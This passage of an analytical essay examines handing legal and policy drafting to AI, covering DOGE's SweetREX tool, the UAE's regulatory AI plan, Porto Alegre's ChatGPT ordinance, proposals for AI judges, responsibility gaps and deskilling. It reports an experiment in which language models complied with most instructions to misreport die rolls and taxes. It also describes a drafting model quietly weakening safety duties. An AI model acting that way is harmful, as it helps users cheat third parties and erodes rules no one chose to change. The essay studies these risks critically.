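A drafting tool could also change policy gradually, through wording. Suppose a department asks a model to put 1,000 safety provisions into plainer English, and 950 keep their meaning. In 40 of the others, an operator who "must" inspect a tank now "should", or a repair due "immediately" is now due "promptly". In the remaining ten, a duty becomes stricter. Each reviewer sees only a few of these changes and takes them for matters of style. The department has weakened 40 duties without anyone deciding to, perhaps only because the softer phrases were more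 common in the model's training text. (Common motifs took over the pictures in the image experiment in much the same way.)

Someone who compared all 1,000 provisions could detect the pattern. If each change were as likely to strengthen a duty as to weaken it, a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 10 would occur about one time in 42,000.

The numbers are invented, and the evidence for such drift is indirect. Ascher describes "contextual drift", in which a model gradually starts to treat a user's premises as settled, but this happens within a single conversation. The best-documented attempt to shift policy across many rules with AI was deliberate. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had a tool for finding regulations to eliminate, called SweetREX after the undergraduate who created it. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026),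 its criteria covered rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications.

According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, DOGE used the tool at HUD to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and an employee said it had made several errors. That is more than 100 sections per working day. HUD's staff were told to treat each proposed elimination as "the default case" and to write down a rationale if they disagreed, according to a document quoted by FedScoop. Agreeing took less effort, which favoured elimination. Similarly, people in the data-labelling experiment accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the corrections.

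SweetREX then drafts both a proposed rule and a direct final rule, according to a workflow guide from HUD (2026). An agency can issue a direct final rule without first taking comments if it expects no objections. Lawyers then edit the drafts. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* adds that DOGE reportedly used the tool to write all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If so, the Transportation Department was not the first agency to draft rules with AI.

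Officials picked the criteria, so this was not drift, but they did not apply them to each of the 1,083 sections. A phrase like "limits business innovation" could cover very little or almost any rule about housing. If the model read it broadly, it would have proposed more eliminations than the officials had in mind. Outsiders would need the prompts and the first outputs to check whether this happened. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, HUD withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE staff there had used AI to identify regulations to change, citing an exemption meant to protect candid discussion among officials.

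### The United Arab Emirates' programme

In April 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office. Its AI system would connect federal and local law with public administration, the courts and policy trends abroad, and would "regularly suggest updates" to the law. In the announcement, which Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* quotes, he also promised to speed up the issuing of legislation by up to 70%.

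A month later, the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet gave more detail in *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). Under the plan, officials would start from a map of existing legislation, simulate a new law's effects before issuing it, and measure its effects afterwards through links to government databases. Such a system could, for example, propose an amendment if the courts kept hearing disputes over the same clause on tenants' deposits. People would still approve and issue every law.

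Transportation Department staff choose a topic and then ask Gemini for a draft, whereas the Emirati system would also suggest what to change, which gives it a part in setting the agenda. Officials can reject a bad suggestion, but they may never consider an amendment that the system didn't suggest. Its suggestions will depend on what the databases record. A worker who is too afraid of her employer to sue leaves no court record, so a system that learns from rulings might find nothing wrong with the law that failed to protect her.

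The 70% figure is a forecast. In May 2025 the Secretariat was still describing a system that "will be designed and built", so nobody could have measured its speed. The Secretariat also predicted that the system would cut the legislative cycle "from months to weeks". Evidence of its actual performance would include how many suggestions officials accepted and rejected, and how long laws drafted with the system took compared with earlier ones.

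The figure is also ambiguous. If laws take 70% less time, a ten-month process takes three months. If the government issues them at a 70% higher rate, the same process takes about six. Either would be difficult to achieve through faster drafting alone. Suppose drafting takes up a share d of the whole process and software makes it s times as fast. Then

share of total time saved = d × (1 − 1/s),

which can't exceed d. If drafting is a quarter of the process, even an instant draft saves no more than 25%. To save 70%, a government would also have to shorten the research, consultation or debate. Better software might shorten the research without loss, but cutting the debate would remove part of what makes the law acceptable to the people it binds.

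A rule about the U.S. Department of Transportation's own procedures illustrates the limit of faster drafting. The department proposed the rule on 16 May 2025, received only 18 comments during the month-long comment period, and published the final version on 27 April 2026, 346 days after the proposal. The department's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) does not break that time down, but a 20-minute first draft would have come before the 346 days began.

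Ohio began revising its administrative law with AI in 2020. Jon Husted, then the state's lieutenant governor, claims that the project eliminated 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. Husted promoted the project, and a word count doesn't show how much of the deleted text was unnecessary.

### A water-meter ordinance in Porto Alegre

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on replacing water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who sponsored it, had written it with ChatGPT and said so only after the vote. Schneier on Security calls the ordinance the first enacted law known to have been written by AI.

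Rosário's colleagues had the text and could have changed or rejected it. In that respect they consented to every word, and a good ordinance does not become a bad one when people learn how it was written. One argument for his silence is that some councillors might otherwise have voted against the proposal because software wrote it, without considering its content.

Councillors decide how carefully to read a bill partly by who wrote it. If a colleague has worked on water policy for years, they may reasonably trust him on the details and save their time for something more contentious. Rosário's silence about using ChatGPT let them extend that trust to sentences he hadn't written. They would have had a similar complaint if a meter manufacturer had drafted the ordinance, although a manufacturer would also have had money at stake. If Rosário had been worried about prejudice, he could have disclosed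 that he used ChatGPT and explained how he had checked the text.

### Can AI-written law serve the public?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and his co-author defend AI-written law as long as the public is heard and people still propose, debate and vote on it. They approve of what Rosário did, except that he failed to disclose it before the vote. They argue that legislators have always relied on staff, interns and lobbyists for drafts, and that AI can help a government listen to more people. They worry most that powerful people will use AI to advance their own interests. They consider invented facts a less important risk because human drafters make mistakes too.

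On a common account of democratic authorship, citizens can regard a law as their own even though they didn't write it, because people they elected could read, amend or reject it, and must face voters at the next election. The body that adopts a clause is its author in this sense, provided that its members understood what they were adopting. Typing the clause does not make someone its author.

Porto Alegre's ordinance comes closest to meeting the conditions. Elected councillors voted on a text about a single local subject, and voters could hold them to account for it. The defence would succeed if the use of AI had been disclosed beforehand.

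In the UAE, humans approve the laws, but residents do not directly elect legislators and cannot vote them out. Schneier and his co-author accept that the plan would mainly give hereditary rulers new tools to enact their preferences. They see more promise in its proposed "interactive platforms", where the public could comment on legislation. These platforms might improve the laws considerably, but the rulers could still ignore every comment, whereas an American agency that ignores a significant comment risks losing in court.

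The Transportation Department is a harder case. Congress authorised it to make rules and the law already requires it to hear the public, so its decisions have a democratic source even though voters did not elect its staff. But this holds only if officials make the decisions. Safety rules involve moral choices, and Skerry, in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, objects that a program cannot make them. For example, the department assigns a monetary value to preventing a death. A program can multiply that value by the number of deaths a valve would prevent, but a person has to choose the value and defend it to bereaved families and to the companies that pay for the valves. If officials follow Zerzan's timetable and mostly proofread, they may collect the public's comments without considering them, and the democratic defence of their rules fails.

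AI also makes it harder for governments to know whose views they are hearing. The memo describes how Southern California's air pollution authority rejected its own proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. A government that counts comments to gauge support or opposition could mistake one organisation's AI-generated comments for the views of a large part of the public.

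Schneier and his co-author identify another difficulty for their own conditions. AI makes it easy to write separate provisions for thousands of special cases, some of which could hide loopholes that nobody notices until they take effect. The political scientist Amy McKay calls such loopholes "microlegislation". Even a short law can become impossible to check. A legislator can think through the eight possible cases that three yes-or-no conditions create, but ten conditions create 1,024. Opponents could use AI to search for the loopholes, but they would need the draft early enough, and a faster process gives them less time.

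The fact that people also make drafting errors is limited reassurance, because courts may find a model's errors harder to resolve. Schneier and his co-author recall a typing error in the 900-page Affordable Care Act that nearly brought down the American health reforms in 2015, before the Supreme Court excused it. The Court could do so because the rest of the Act showed what Congress had been trying to achieve. If a model adds an exception that no legislator noticed, a judge may find no legislative intent behind it.

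## Arguments for and against handing the work over

Some people judge delegated work only by its results, so they would accept a good clause in a law even if no legislator had noticed it. Others also care how the work was produced. Further arguments concern who is responsible for the work, what happens to the skills of people who stop doing it, and whether delegation makes it easier to do wrong.

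### Judging the work by its results

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that if a program wrote judicial opinions as well as human judges do, courts should in principle let it decide cases. He was writing before ChatGPT existed and offered this as a thought experiment. The argument has four premises:

1. What matters is whether the output gives people what they need, not how the program arrives at it.
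2. The program has to match the average person it would replace. It doesn't have to be perfect.
3. A good opinion is one that persuades expert readers that its result is correct.
4. An assistant whose drafts almost never need correcting can be promoted to make the decisions, as law firms promote associates to partner.

Volokh proposes a test named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. About ten average judges and the program write opinions on the same ten or so cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. In a real case, the program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion was most persuasive. Volokh would test fact-finding differently, using recorded testimony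 from cases where the organisers know the truth.

Ten cases are too few to reveal rare faults, such as a precedent invented in one case out of 20, but a court could fix that by testing more cases. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) raises the more basic objection that a valid judgment has to rest on legal reasons. On this view, even a program that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would have no legal reasons, because it would be relying on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

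Volokh responds to this kind of objection in his essay. He imagines two programs. Judge Hal applies legal rules that programmers have coded, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and filters them by comparing them with precedents. If expert readers find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. He accepts that the reasons a program prints may not be what produced its decision, but he thinks human judges often can't tell why they reached their decisions either.

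Volokh's design is better than a program that predicts the winner and then writes an opinion to match. If a tenant shows that her landlord's best argument fails, an opinion in the landlord's favor should become less persuasive, so her arguments can still affect the outcome. But a persuasive opinion can still be wrong. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation because they have decades of practice, which probably does protect them against appeals to emotion. But they would not catch *Cousins*, the invented case in the Mississippi order, unless they looked it up.

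*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that comparing AI with flawed humans leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Volokh would let the panel score opinions for compassion as well as legal accuracy. That answers the objection if people want compassionate rulings, but not if they want a judge who feels compassion.

Volokh doesn't discuss art, but the equivalent test there would be a blind comparison of songs or stories. That test would miss how similar the AI stories in the writers'-room experiment were to each other, because the similarity is visible only across several stories.

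### Valuing the work because a person did it

Part of the value of some work depends on who did it, and a blind test can't measure that part because it hides who did the work. When a widow reads a eulogy for her husband, the mourners have come to hear what she would say about him, even if ChatGPT could write a better speech. This argument applies to a eulogy, a love song and perhaps a novel, but not to the music in a lift or to Botto's pictures, whose buyers presumably want them to be made by a machine.

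In law, the same argument appears as a right to a human decision. Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that judges may not treat an algorithm's risk score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. According to *The right to human decision*, many governments, including those of Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, have endorsed some form of this right.

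Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looks for a justification and considers four:

- accuracy across the whole population,
- a person's interest in taking part and in giving and receiving reasons,
- the demand that the state reason properly and treat each case individually, and
- harmful effects on other people.

He concludes that none of them supports a general right. Instead, he would usually favor letting people go to court to enforce a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score of 20% is well calibrated if about 20 of every 100 people who receive it go on to do what it predicts. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

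Two of his examples show the appeal of that view. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a program that was good at finding defective water pipes after residents pressed for human decisions, and the people who took over found far fewer of them. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged a woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. A right to the better decision would have kept Flint's program and corrected Taylor's record, while a right to a human decision would have helped only Taylor.

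Someone who believes a litigant is owed a human judge can accept much of this. Huq was writing mainly about predictive tools, such as bail scores. He thinks machines suit decisions that governments make in large numbers and have enough past data on, which excludes many matters now settled at trial. But that limit is technical, so a litigant who relies on it loses her protection once a program can handle her kind of case. If she is owed a hearing from a person who could change his mind, as well as an accurate result, the reason must still hold when the software improves. The right could be limited to cases where someone stands to lose her home or her children, with parking fines left to a program.

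Huq also suggests that claims to a human decision are about when people take part, since almost every automated system involves people somewhere. Nevada's plan for disputed unemployment benefits shows why timing matters. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that the plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A tool would process the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a result with its own analysis. A human referee would sign the recommendation if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy. A person would make every final decision, but a claimant could reasonably doubt that anyone had considered her evidence in five minutes, and the referee would know that disagreeing would start an investigation.

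Volokh concedes that public refusal to accept AI judges may be reason enough not to have them. He expects attitudes to change, though, as they did with in vitro fertilisation, whose approval in American polls rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman warn that AI adjudication could instead make the legal system more alienating and harder to understand. Even if one of these predictions comes true, it won't determine what litigants are owed.

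### Having someone who answers for it

Most people would agree that nobody should be bound or harmed by a decision for which no one can answer. The dispute is over whether delegating work to a machine leaves anyone in that position.

The usual argument for a responsibility gap assumes that a person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. As Kiener (2025) notes, the AI systems that perform best tend to be the hardest to control and understand, so perhaps nobody meets both conditions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre narrows his claim. Commanders who knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes are responsible, as are programmers who built it to commit them. A gap is most plausible when nobody knew the weapon could commit war crimes.

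Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts replies to the responsibility gap into those that deny it exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a serious problem. Daniel Tigard denies it exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He opposes both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume there is one. He regards moral responsibility as flexible enough to cover new technology.

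His position is easier to assess if we divide responsibility into three parts: whether an act reflects somebody's character or values, whether somebody can be asked to give reasons for it, and whether somebody may fairly be blamed or made to pay. In the case of the tenant who loses her home because of an invented fact in a generated order, the first part is missing, because the fact reflects nobody's values. But the judge can still be asked why she signed the order, and the court can be made to reopen the case and pay for the tenant's hotel. Whether a philosopher sees a gap in responsibility here may depend on whether she is looking for a guilty mind or for someone to put things right.

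Kiener goes further and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility, since many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes. In the tenant's case, they could include the vendor, the official who bought the system, the clerk and the judge. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it doesn't help the tenant much if each of them sends her to the next. She needs the court to have named one of them in advance.

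Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, even the best option sacrifices something important. Suppose two good parents live in different countries and a court must decide where their daughter will live. According to Danaher, people cope with such choices by telling themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by handing it to somebody else, or by making it and bearing the psychological consequences. Each of these has a drawback. Handing the choice to a person only moves the burden to them, but a machine feels no guilt, so delegating to it does less harm. We get that benefit only if we accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

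The argument works best where the options are so evenly balanced that nobody could give the losing side a convincing reason. A hospital with one free bed and two equally sick patients might use a lottery for a similar purpose. The argument is weaker in court, where the parent who loses custody may care less about the judge's peace of mind than about having someone to argue with. Posner, who would have a person toss the coin in close cases, wants to keep the burden that Danaher would remove. Officials might also describe ordinary choices as tragic to avoid answering for them. Deciding whether to evict a tenant who missed two payments may be unpleasant, but the law usually provides reasons.

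For legal work, the principle supports putting a condition on delegation more than banning it. Before a court or agency uses a system, a particular person should have a duty to explain its errors, correct them and arrange compensation. That person needs enough time and access to find the errors; otherwise the institution has only appointed someone to take the blame. A songwriter can meet the same condition more easily by putting her name on the song and dealing with complaints.

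### Keeping the skill to check it

Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) is the usual starting point for the argument from skill. Vallor begins with factory automation, which made the skills of machinists and artisans less valuable in the 20th century but also created demand for new ones. Information technology could do the same to moral skills. Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

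One argument against delegating work to a system is that people learn to judge a piece of work largely by doing that kind of work. The longer they delegate, the less they practice and the worse they become at checking the results. A clerk who has drafted 50 eviction orders knows to look for the date of the notice, which often decides the case, but one who has only approved drafts may not notice that it is missing.

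Vallor's paper offers a hypothesis and illustrates it with automated weapons, new media and social robots. Some of the best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which covered four Polish centres that had started to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of cases before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from weighing evidence. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and the drop appeared within months.

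Courts could lose skills faster than hospitals because law clerks usually serve only a year or two. If every new clerk in a court learns the job by editing generated drafts, within two years the court may have no clerk who learned it any other way, though its judges would still know how to write drafts themselves until they retired.

Losing a skill often does no harm if a reliable tool replaces it. Few accountants can add long columns of figures in their heads, but their accounts are no worse for it because calculators are almost never wrong. A drafting system that still omits facts needs a reviewer who would have thought of them. New skills also replace old ones, as Vallor stresses, and a clerk who no longer drafts may become very good at catching a model's typical mistakes. But it is not clear how she would learn to notice missing facts from editing alone.

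Volokh concedes in a footnote that if courts relied on AI judges for long enough, few people might still know much about law. He expects that enough scholars and activists would still understand the legal system to evaluate the programs. The concession is a large one because his argument from results depends on a panel that can recognise a good opinion. If delegation weakens the panel's expertise, programs could keep passing the test while their opinions got worse.

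A court could reduce the risk by having its clerks write, say, one order in ten without AI assistance. The extra time this takes would offset some of the time the system saves.

Illustrators and musicians need such a rule less. A producer who never learns an instrument may make duller records, but listeners can hear that for themselves, and a dull record can't lead to someone's eviction the way a badly drafted legal document can.

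### Making it easier to cheat

People who would not lie themselves may be willing to let a machine do it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the simplest, 597 people each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

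Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple program and instruct it in one of three ways. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were nearly the same.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
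| Picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". With the dial, she could choose a setting that favoured profit and leave the misreporting to the program. Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. The figure for the dial depends on how they counted, since they treated any setting even one notch short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the pattern held when they relabelled the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers instead.

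Next, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. When the instructions called for full cheating, many human agents reported honestly instead, even though they were paid to comply. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

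In a further experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. This time people did ask machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

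Warnings helped, but general ones only a little. The researchers tried three messages, ranging from a reminder about fairness and integrity to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, and placed each either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The flat ban at the end of the request worked best, but it is also the hardest to use widely because someone has to write a new ban for every task.

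Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying about the die, and people might behave better or worse with more to gain. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. But three of the four were harder to influence with warnings than GPT-4, the oldest, so refusals may not improve with each release.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group loses out unless its members contribute enough between them, possibly because people who set a strategy in advance are less tempted to hold back at the last moment. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people chose other people to divide money for them and tended to pick those who would give the least away. Moral distance is thus an old problem that arises with human agents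 too. Köbis and colleagues add that a human agent may refuse, and that some ways of instructing a machine are worse than others.

Instructions for creative and legal work often state a goal rather than explicit rules. A producer can ask for a song that a certain singer's fans will stream, without asking for a copy of her voice. A lawyer can ask for the most convincing brief possible without asking where the cited authorities came from. Köbis and colleagues did not test songs or briefs, but their results suggest that a tool should make its user spell out such requests. They also recommend letting people do the task themselves, perhaps as the default. Of the participants who had tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future.

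### Telling drift from legitimate change

All these arguments compare delegated work with some standard, and standards change. Art often changes when somebody breaks a norm. In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon rejected Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, which is now one of the most admired paintings of its century. Manet needed no one's permission to paint it. But law changes through procedures, such as a vote in parliament or a ruling by a higher court, and a clerk has no authority to rewrite a rule because she has a better idea.

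Drift differs from both. A plausible test asks whether somebody chose the change, gave reasons for it and can reverse it.

| Change | Did somebody choose it? | Did they give reasons? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manet paints in a way the Salon rejects | Yes | He didn't have to | Other painters can ignore it |
| A legislature changes who pays legal costs | Yes | Yes, in debate | Yes, by another vote |
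| A generated paragraph on costs spreads through a court's orders | No | No | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Thousands of illustrators end up with the same stormy light | Each chose a picture, but nobody chose the trend | No | Each can, but may not see the need |

The test has to be adjusted for each practice. In art, reasons are optional. In law, the person who chose must also have had the authority to choose, which the clerk lacks, and reversing a rule may not undo the harm it has already done.

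Courts could hand decisions over to AI deliberately or gradually, without anyone choosing to. Volokh thinks AI judges in the United States would need to be authorised by a constitutional amendment, backed by broad public support and long experience with AI assistants. But suppose a court's judges correct fewer of an AI's drafts each year, until they correct none. The program would then be deciding the cases, though nobody had voted for it. The outcome would be almost the same as under Volokh's amendment, but without the public debate or any obvious way to undo it.

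A model trained on old judgments may keep applying values that the public has abandoned, even though no one decided to keep them. Volokh would replace AI judges about every three years and have a human panel test the new versions, so that the panel's changing views could influence the law. He sees value in stability for a supreme court, so the members of its panel might serve staggered 18-year terms.

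A harder problem is that many legitimate changes would fail the test. Nobody decided that English should drop "thou" or that musicians should develop the blues. Musicians heard one another, kept what they liked and dropped the rest. This seems acceptable because the people who used the new forms could hear them and were free to do otherwise. An illustrator who can't see that thousands of others have received the same stormy light doesn't have that chance, and neither does a reviewer who sees only three of 40 softened safety rules.

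The test concerns how a norm changed, not whether the old one was good. In practice, though, it favours whichever norm came first. Construction arbitrators might, for example, habitually reject claims for extra work approved only by telephone, even though no one ever chose or defended that practice. If a program began to accept such claims, a reviewer who asked for reasons only for the change would restore a practice that fails the same test.

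Drift can also improve things. A court's generated orders might become easier for tenants to understand without any judge having asked for it. It would be silly to bring back the old jargon just because nobody had authorised its removal. The judges could compare the two styles, decide which they prefer and say why. If they chose the plain style, they would then have adopted it deliberately. They should be just as willing to ask why the arbitrators' telephone rule, or any other old habit, is worth keeping.
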